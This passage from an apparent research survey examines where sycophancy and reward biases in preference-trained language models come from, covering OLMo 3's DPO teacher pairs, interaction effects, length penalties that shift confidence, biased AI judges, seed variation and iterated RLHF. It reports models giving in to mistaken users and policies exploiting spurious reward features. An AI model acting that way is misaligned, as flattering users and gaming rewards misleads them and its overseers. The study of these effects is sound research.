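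The labels therefore favour correcting a mistaken user, probably because Qwen3-0.6B has less factual knowledge and corrects fewer mistakes. A student that learned about agreement directly from these pairs should have become less sycophantic, but it could still have learned a related habit that the judge didn't grade, such as apologising readily or treating the user's latest message as authoritative.

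Attempts to find the responsible pairs also failed. Removing up to 60,000 of a probe's highest-ranked pairs hardly reduced the rate, although the same method had worked well for harmful compliance in OLMo 2. Fel, Kowal and colleagues (2026), in *Shaping & Monitoring Models through their Internal Representations*, repeated the attempt with a probe that steered the behaviour more effectively. Removing 30,000 pairs produced a statistically significant but small reduction. Their AI judge classed fewer than 1% of the replies as sycophantic, and more of those were rejected than chosen.

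The effect of dataset size helps explain these failures. Blank and colleagues trained students on random samples of the Qwen3 pairs:

| Number of pairs | Gives in to an objection |
|---|---|
| 10,000 | 14.3% |
| 20,000 | 17.9% |
| 50,000 | 27.3% |
| 75,000 | 31.1% |
| 100,000 | 33.0% |

The student's rate of sycophancy grew roughly in step with its ability to tell chosen from rejected responses. Since 75,000 random pairs were enough to match the released model, filtering the data would only work if some pairs mattered far more than average, and there may be no such pairs. Training on the 25,000 pairs that logit-linear selection picked as most likely to teach sycophancy made the student no more sycophantic than training on 25,000 random pairs with OLMo 3's settings.

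The system prompts tried for that selection differed widely in their effect. One that described the model as extremely sycophantic and always agreeing with the user raised the rate of giving in by less than one point. Another, which said the model yields to social pressure and changes disputed answers, raised it by 16 points. Someone who searches for a habit using the wrong description could easily miss it.

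### The teachers' sycophancy or their size?

Larger teachers usually gave in more often than smaller ones from the same family, so a student could have learned from something else that comes with size. In the published rates for the 15 new students and the original one, the log ratio of the teachers' sizes predicts the student's sycophancy slightly better than the log ratio of the teachers' sycophancy rates does (R² of 0.82 compared with 0.77).

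The most informative students are those whose smaller teacher was the more sycophantic one. All of them started from the SFT checkpoint's 12.5%:

| Chosen teacher (gives in) | Rejected teacher (gives in) | Student gives in |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 14B (5.3%) | Qwen3 4B (6.7%) | 24.5% |
| Qwen3 4B (6.7%) | Qwen3 14B (5.3%) | 6.6% |
| OLMo 2 32B (27.1%) | OLMo 2 7B (46.4%) | 11.9% |
| OLMo 2 7B (46.4%) | OLMo 2 32B (27.1%) | 17.9% |

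With the Qwen3 teachers, the student became more sycophantic when the larger but slightly less sycophantic model wrote the chosen responses. With the OLMo 2 teachers, it became more sycophantic when the smaller but more sycophantic model wrote them. The Qwen3 teachers were nearly equal in sycophancy and the OLMo 2 teachers were far apart, so perhaps size and sycophancy both matter, and whichever differs more between the teachers has the larger effect. Four students are too few to be sure, and the published margins of error cover variation between questions but not between training runs.

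Qwen3-0.6B's behaviour suggests how model size might contribute to sycophancy. It almost never gave in to a bare objection, but it gave in 59.1% of the time when the user named another answer. A model confident in its answers would resist both. Qwen3-0.6B probably repeats its earlier answer letter unless the user supplies a new one to copy, while a larger model responds to the objection itself. A student trained to prefer the larger model's responses may therefore learn to respond more to what the user has just said, which is usually good. This is a guess, and OLMo 3's scores on IFEval, a test of following precise instructions, don't support it, since they hardly changed during DPO (81.7 before and 82.0 after).

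Fel and colleagues showed that DPO can improve the student without making it give in more often. They found a direction in the SFT model's activations that separates replies that give in from replies that hold firm. During DPO, they added a penalty on how much the gap between the chosen and rejected scores depended on that direction. The resulting model kept DPO's gains on six benchmarks, while its sycophancy stayed near the SFT level. The method also worked on OLMo 2 13B and OLMo 3 32B, though ordinary DPO had raised sycophancy less in the 32B model. However, the penalty would block the increase whatever its cause, so we can't tell from its success which difference between the teachers was responsible.

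Researchers could settle the question by training one copy of a model to give in and another to hold firm, then having the first write the chosen responses and the second write the rejected ones. The two teachers would be equal in size and general ability, so any rise in the student's sycophancy would have to come from their difference in sycophancy.

### A source without a biased annotator

Blank and colleagues attribute the rise to the choice of teachers combined with a contrastive objective, and their evidence for the combination is strong. Replacing the Qwen3 pairs with GPT-judged ones removed more than half of the rise, and so did replacing DPO with SFT. Of the six possible sources, the choice of responses to compare fits best. The larger model's response was usually better, so the labels were mostly right, and the objective passed on a difference already in the data.

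No annotator judged the Qwen3 pairs, so their labels cannot have introduced a human preference for agreement. That preference could have had an earlier effect, if it helped make Qwen3-32B more sycophantic. The result is also not evidence against the annotator-based explanation for other models, such as GPT-4o. But it does mean that a jump in sycophancy during preference optimisation is not, by itself, evidence of biased annotators.

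The transfer also crossed model families. Qwen3 and Llama teachers changed an OLMo student, so choosing teachers from another family would not have protected OLMo 3. By contrast, *Subliminal Learning Crosses Modalities* (2026) reports that teacher and student had to share a base model in the best-known experiments on hidden transfer, where a student picks up a teacher's trait from unrelated data such as number sequences. Other developers use the recipe too. *Instella-MoE Technical Report* (2026) describes DPO on pairs written by the same two Qwen3 models.

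Blank and colleagues recommend choosing teachers with similar levels of sycophancy, which in practice means drawing on a large pool of them. Using a large pool is probably safer than relying on similarity alone, because Qwen3 14B and 4B were already closely matched, and the student's rate of giving in still nearly doubled when the 14B model wrote the chosen responses.

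## When do these experiments fail to identify the source?

Blank and colleagues traced OLMo 3's sycophancy to the combination of the choice of teachers and a contrastive objective. Such causes are hard to separate because the effect of changing one depends on the other. Statisticians call this an interaction, and it can leave the source of a bias ambiguous even when every measurement is perfect.

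### Two causes, four models

Suppose that a developer trains a model with every combination of two sets of labels and two objectives, then measures how often each model agrees with a mistaken user:

| | Objective A | Objective B |
|---|---|---|
| Clean labels | 10% | 15% |
| Biased labels | 20% | 45% |

Starting from clean labels and objective A, changing only the labels adds 10 points and changing only the objective adds 5. Together these account for 15 of the 35 points between the best and worst models. The other 20 appear only when both change. Starting from the worst model, cleaning only the labels removes 30 points and restoring only objective A removes 25. These effects sum to 55 points, which is more than the entire 35-point difference.

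The developer could make the changes one after the other and credit each with the rise it brings, but the credit then depends on the order. Changing the labels first credits them with 10 points and the objective with 25, while changing the objective first credits it with 5 and the labels with 30. Averaging over both orders gives the labels 20 points and the objective 15, which add up to the total rise of 35.

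This average is called the Shapley value. Jansma (2026), in *Climate-model factor separation with Shapley values and efficient sampling*, distinguishes finding an interaction from dividing it among the factors. The four rates are enough to calculate the interaction, which is 20 points. The Shapley value then assigns half of it to each factor. *Why did the distribution change?* (2021) lists the rules behind this split, such as giving nothing to a factor that never makes a difference. The rules are sensible, but they are a convention, and no measurement could show that the labels "really" contributed 20 points.

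The averages also hide how much the developer would gain by cleaning the worst model's labels. Rates of 10%, 30%, 25% and 45% would give the same shares of 20 and 15 points with no interaction, but cleaning those labels would then remove 20 points, compared with 30 in the original example. So it is better to publish all four rates than the two shares.

Whether there is an interaction at all can depend on the scale. *Strengthening the Reporting of Observational Studies in Epidemiology (STROBE)*, a guide for medical researchers, warns that effects can combine differently as differences and as ratios, and that neither scale points to a mechanism. If the worst model had agreed 30% of the time, there would be a 5-point interaction in differences but none in ratios, because biased labels double the rate and objective B multiplies it by 1.5. Odds are a natural scale for preference optimisation because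 the exact solution multiplies them. Multiplying the separate effects on the odds predicts a rate of 28%. The 45% in the example is above the rate predicted on each of the three scales, so there is an interaction on all of them.

Testing two versions of all six possible sources would take 64 models. Changing the sources one at a time in a few random orders, a long-established way to estimate Shapley values, would take fewer, at most 27 for five orders. But this estimates only each source's share, not the individual interactions. Training every combination of the two or three most likely sources is usually more informative. For OLMo 3, measuring the interaction between the pairs and the objective would also require a model fine-tuned on the chosen responses from the GPT-judged pairs alone.

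### When removing one bias changes another

Researchers often test a suspected source by removing it. If they penalise length in the reward and the answers get shorter, they may conclude that they have found the source of the padding and fixed it. Lamparth, Fein and colleagues argue in *Reward Bias Substitution* (2026) that shorter answers are not enough evidence of a fix. Spurious features correlate with one another, so a policy that can no longer earn reward through length may earn it through a confident tone instead.

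They compare the policy optimised for the original reward with the one optimised for the corrected reward. The outcome depends on whether the true reward changes, and on whether the average of any other spurious feature changes:

| True reward | Other spurious features unchanged | Another spurious feature changes |
|---|---|---|
| Rises | Success | Contaminated success |
| Stays the same | No effect | Neutral substitution |
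| Falls | Overcorrection | Harmful substitution |

A further category covers corrections whose outcome depends on the data that the developer used to estimate them.

Developers usually check a correction by scoring a fixed set of test responses. Lamparth and colleagues use a single example to prove that no score computed from such a set can reliably distinguish success from contaminated success, substitution or overcorrection, even if the score uses the true reward of every response.

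Let each response have a length, a level of confidence and a quality. The true reward is the quality, the reward model adds up all three, and the correction removes length from the sum. Each feature has a variance of 1, and everything is normally distributed. As in the covariance formula for optimisation, the effect of the correction depends on how the features vary together in the reference model's responses:

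change in average confidence = −Cov_ref(length, confidence) / β

change in average quality = −Cov_ref(length, quality) / β

Four reference models then give four different outcomes (the changes are in units of 1/β):

| Covariance of length with confidence | Covariance of length with quality | Change in confidence | Change in quality | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | −0.5 | 0 | +0.5 | Success |
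| 0.5 | −0.5 | −0.5 | +0.5 | Contaminated success |
| 0.5 | Slightly positive | −0.5 | Slightly negative | Harmful substitution |
| 0 | 0.5 | 0 | −0.5 | Overcorrection |

The test responses, the reward model and the correction are the same in every row, so any score based on them is also the same.

The third row counts as substitution even though confidence falls, because the definition covers any change in an untargeted feature, including an improvement. The theorem also covers the harmful changes people worry about. If length and confidence have a covariance of −0.5, the correction raises average confidence from 0.5 to 1.

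The remedy is to sample answers from both policies and measure their quality and several other features. A second theorem shows that this is enough to identify the outcome, which is true almost by definition because these measurements define the categories. Best-of-N can provide a first check without training.

### How strong are the assumptions?

The impossibility result assumes that the test responses follow a different distribution from the reference model's, as they usually do in public benchmarks. If they came from the reference model and β were known, a developer could reweight them using the exact solution and estimate the outcome in advance. The estimate would be unreliable if the optimised policy often gave responses that the reference model rarely gives.

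The theorem shows that a test score can mislead, but not how often. Test scores may still be useful in many cases, though Lamparth and colleagues cite a case in which the reward model that scored highest on a standard benchmark produced the weakest policy when used for PPO training.

The positive result is harder to apply because it requires the true reward and a full list of spurious features, and nobody has either for open-ended answers. Finding no substitution therefore rules it out only among the measured features. The method also compares averages, so it would miss a policy that became more confident on hard questions and less confident on easy ones by the same amount.

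Scores that depend only on how a reward model ranks responses also fail to reflect changes in the scale of the rewards. Halving every reward leaves the ranking unchanged but affects the policy in the same way as doubling β. In the egg example with β = 0.5, halving the rewards would cut the share of long answers from 58% to 37%. If a correction shrinks the rewards, a developer may credit it with removing a bias when it has only weakened the optimisation. Developers can check for this by reporting the spread of the rewards before and after the correction, and by comparing the policies after rescaling the rewards to the same spread.

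### A length penalty that lowered accuracy

Lamparth and colleagues also tested a length correction in training. They trained Llama 3.2 3B Instruct with GRPO on the reward

reward model's score − λ × (number of tokens / 100)

with λ set to 0, 4 or 8, and four random seeds for each value. As λ rose from 0 to 8, the average answer shortened from 204 tokens to 170. The model's average stated confidence rose from 0.80 to 0.84, while its accuracy on TriviaQA, a set of factual questions with free-form answers, fell from 56% to 41%. Its confidence also became a worse guide to whether it was right, with an AUROC of 0.65 instead of 0.72. Accuracy on multiple-choice questions did not change, and sycophancy showed no significant change.

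With no penalty, confidence and TriviaQA accuracy stayed at the starting model's level, which is good evidence that the penalty caused the changes. Someone who compared only the starting and final models could easily have blamed the reward model or its labels for the overconfidence.

It is less clear that the policy was making up for lost reward by sounding confident. Hedges take up words, so a length penalty discourages them directly. Shorter answers may also leave the model less room to work towards the right fact, which would be overcorrection, not substitution. The 15-point drop in accuracy is also much larger than the 4-point rise in confidence. A useful control would be to train with the length penalty but without the reward model's score. If confidence rose just as much, shortening the answers would explain the rise without substitution.

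Trying weaker penalties would also help. Lamparth and colleagues suggest applying different fractions of a correction and checking whether any of them improves the true reward. If one does, the full correction was too strong; otherwise, the feature probably carried useful information about quality.

They also re-examined two published corrections, including one from *One Bias After Another*, which some of them had co-written. The other correction estimates how reward varies with length and subtracts the estimated effect. Across all prompts in AlpacaEval, a set of open-ended requests, it reduced the average strength of the correlation between reward and length from 0.316 to 0.037. But a policy chooses between answers to the same prompt, and within prompts, four of the five reward models ended up favouring shorter answers. In three of them, the correlation with length was stronger than before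 the correction.

Lamparth and colleagues surveyed 30 published methods for reducing such biases and found that none had the evidence needed to establish success. With five methods, true reward fell in at least one setting, though for two of them it fell only in the new tests. For another 12, researchers measured an improvement in the optimised policy but did not report a stated list of other features. For the remaining 13, they did not measure the change in the policy's true reward.

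The 30 methods may still have worked, since Lamparth and colleagues set a demanding standard and a lack of evidence doesn't show that substitution occurred. They say that harmful substitution remains possible even for the twelve methods that showed an improvement, although their definition excludes it when true reward rises. Presumably they doubt that the published win rates measure true reward. The more useful finding is that no method's evaluation measured the trained policy's confidence, which a length penalty is especially likely to affect.

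### Features that cannot change alone

Experiments on single features also require changing one feature at a time. Double rewriting, as in RATE, can cancel a rewriter's habitual corrections, but some features cannot vary independently. For example, a long answer with 20 exclamation marks has no ten-character counterfactual that keeps them all.

Other features tend to occur together even though neither requires the other. Lamparth and colleagues analysed 14,375 replies by eight models to people whom Reddit users had judged to be in the wrong. Replies that sided with the person were about 125 characters shorter than the others, after adjusting for the model and the prompt. A rewriter that turns a critical reply into a supportive one may therefore also shorten it, and an experimenter could conclude that agreement was rewarded when the reward was actually for brevity.

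The best control is to measure a list of other features in both versions and discard pairs in which any of them changed much. Researchers should also include pairs in which the rewriter paraphrases the response but leaves the tested feature alone. Any consistent change in score on those pairs comes from the rewriting itself. For countable features, such as exclamation marks, the number per 100 words is easier to hold constant than the total.

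### Judges that share the bias

Many of these experiments use an AI judge to measure the trained model. If the judge has the same bias as the labels, the bias will look like an improvement. Adding more judges doesn't help if they all share the bias, just as adding more annotators doesn't reveal a taste they all share. Suppose three judges each score long answers a point too high. Their average is also a point too high, and neither checking whether they agree nor swapping the order of the answers will reveal the error.

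In *An LLM-Native Psychometric Instrument Reveals a Self-Report–Behavior Gap Across 25 Models* (2026), for example, AI judges' ratings of how wordy a response was had a correlation of 0.87 with its length, compared with 0.44 for human ratings. The AI judges seem to have treated length and wordiness as nearly the same, though a long answer may need every sentence. Their ratings of a model's behaviour also tended to match the model's description of itself, while human ratings did not. Length, formatting and enthusiasm did not explain that match, so controlling for obvious features would not have removed it.

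Judges may also favour responses from their own model or its relatives. But a judge may score its own responses higher because they are better, so *Beyond the Surface* (2025) subtracts a gold judgement of each response's quality from the judge's score. *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?* (2026) takes cases in which the judge's own answer was wrong or inferior, and compares how often the judge favours that answer with how often it favours a similarly poor answer from another model. This baseline is needed because a judge that cannot solve a problem will also misjudge other models' answers to it.

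The most useful control for tracing the source of a bias is to vary the judge as well. *Who Judges Matters* (2026) has judges from different model families each score responses from every family. Researchers could similarly train a model on each judge's labels, then have every judge grade every model. If each model gets its highest grades from the judge that labelled its training pairs, the grades partly reflect the judges' own preferences. Judges from all families may still share a bias, so some grades should rest on other evidence, such as checkable facts, careful human judgements, or pairs in which the longer answer only repeats itself.

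### The same recipe twice

Two training runs with the same data and settings can produce different models, because the random seed changes the order of the data and other details. *Fine-Tuning Lowers Safety and Disrupts Evaluation Consistency* (2025) describes five such runs for each of several models. In the most extreme case, a 1-billion-parameter Llama model's harmfulness score ranged from 0.73 to 0.82, depending on the seed. Fine-tuning made every model more harmful, so the direction of the effect was clear, but its size was uncertain.

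The error bars in most papers leave out variation between training runs and usually show only how much a score might change with a different sample of test questions. In *Thinking in a Low-Resource Language* (2026), the variation between training runs was about twice as large as the variation from sampling questions. Results can vary even more between runs with reinforcement learning. *Why2Speak* (2026) reports one effect as +0.046, −0.070 and +0.110 in three runs with the same reward, so a researcher who trained only once could have found a positive or a negative effect depending on the seed.

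Interactions are especially vulnerable to variation between runs because they combine the errors of four models. Suppose that runs of the same recipe vary with a standard deviation of 4 points. With one run per cell in the two-by-two example, the 20-point interaction has a standard error of 8 points and a 95% interval from about 4 to 36. Four runs per cell would narrow the interval to about 12 to 28.

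Some results vary much less from run to run. *Faithful Activation Verbalization* (2026) compares scores before and after DPO within each of five seeds. The gain on one measure averaged 0.089, with a standard deviation of only 0.010. In *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (2026), five repeated fine-tunes varied little compared with the effects of 0.3 to 0.6 reported elsewhere in the paper, although the repeats covered only one setting on one model. Liu and colleagues repeated their experiments on partisan preferences with three seeds and got the same overall pattern. DPO generally made their results less sensitive to the seed.

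No single margin of error therefore applies to all such experiments. Researchers need to repeat the unchanged recipe several times and treat a difference between two recipes as real only if it clearly exceeds the variation between the repeats. Using the same seeds for every recipe makes the comparison more precise when the seed affects all the recipes similarly.

Repeating an experiment is particularly important when researchers noticed its result because it was striking. In *Iterative Finetuning is Mostly Idempotent*, Roe, Sanderson and colleagues (2026) planted traits in models and then repeatedly fine-tuned models on their predecessors' outputs. The traits occasionally grew, but when the researchers repeated two of those cases with new seeds, sycophancy grew in five of ten repeats and superstitious optimism in none.

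### From small models to large ones

Most of the experiments that retrain a policy use open models with fewer than 15 billion parameters, because they are affordable and their training data are available. The same causes may have different strengths in a large commercial model. For example, a model that judges quality more accurately may rely less on length, so confounded pairs might bias it less. A larger model may also be better at learning subtle regularities in the labels. DPO raised sycophancy less in the larger OLMo 3 model, but two sizes are not enough to establish a trend.

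Researchers can test the effect of size by training several models from one family on the same preference pairs and predicting the result for the largest before they train it. They should repeat this in another family, since Lamparth and colleagues' theorem shows that the same correction can succeed with one reference model and fail with another. Outsiders can test whether a closed model has the bias, but only its developer can retrain it with one ingredient changed. An experiment on an open model can at most show that a proposed cause is plausible for the closed one.

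### When today's policy writes tomorrow's pairs

The experiments so far mostly study one round of preference optimisation, but many developers repeat the process, collecting new judgements on the latest policy's responses. According to *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF* (2025), developers originally did this because reward models had seen too few high-scoring responses to judge them well. Repeated rounds make it harder to separate the sources of a bias, because a bias in the first round's labels becomes part of the second round's reference model and affects which responses the annotators compare.

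In the earlier example of annotators who prefer agreement 60% of the time, one round at 1/β = 1 raises the rate of agreement from 20% to 27%. If each further round starts from the latest policy and uses it as the reference model, the rate rises to 36%, 46%, 56% and finally 65%. Five weak rounds have the same effect as one round with five times the optimisation pressure. The labels' slight lean towards agreement caused the whole rise from 20%, but someone who studied only the fifth round would find a reference model that already agreed 56% of the time and a rise of just 9 points, and might conclude that the labels hardly mattered.

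Roe and colleagues found a similar difference between continuing training and restarting it. They planted traits such as superstitious optimism in Qwen3-4B-Instruct, then ran repeated rounds of DPO with the latest model's responses always chosen and the original model's rejected. When each round continued from the latest model, the trait usually grew or held steady, and in some runs it reached an extreme. When each round restarted from the original model, the growth mostly disappeared. In the one exception, which combined a constant learning rate with a large dataset, the trait stopped growing after the second round.

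The setup built in a preference for the newest model, so it does not show that real users would have one. Roe and colleagues suggest that sycophancy could grow in the same way, but their DPO experiments did not include sycophancy. The experiments also used small datasets, only two model families, and 12 test questions per trait.

To separate the effects of the weights and the preference pairs, a developer could split training into four versions after an early round. Two would continue from the latest weights and two would restart from the original model. In each group, one version would train on newly collected pairs and the other on the first round's pairs. If the bias grows only in the versions that continue from the latest weights, accumulated training is responsible. If it grows only in the versions trained on new pairs, the changing responses or labels are responsible. If it grows only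 with both, the two interact. The developer can run this test after noticing a bias only if they kept the old checkpoints, the preference pairs, and a record of which model wrote each response.
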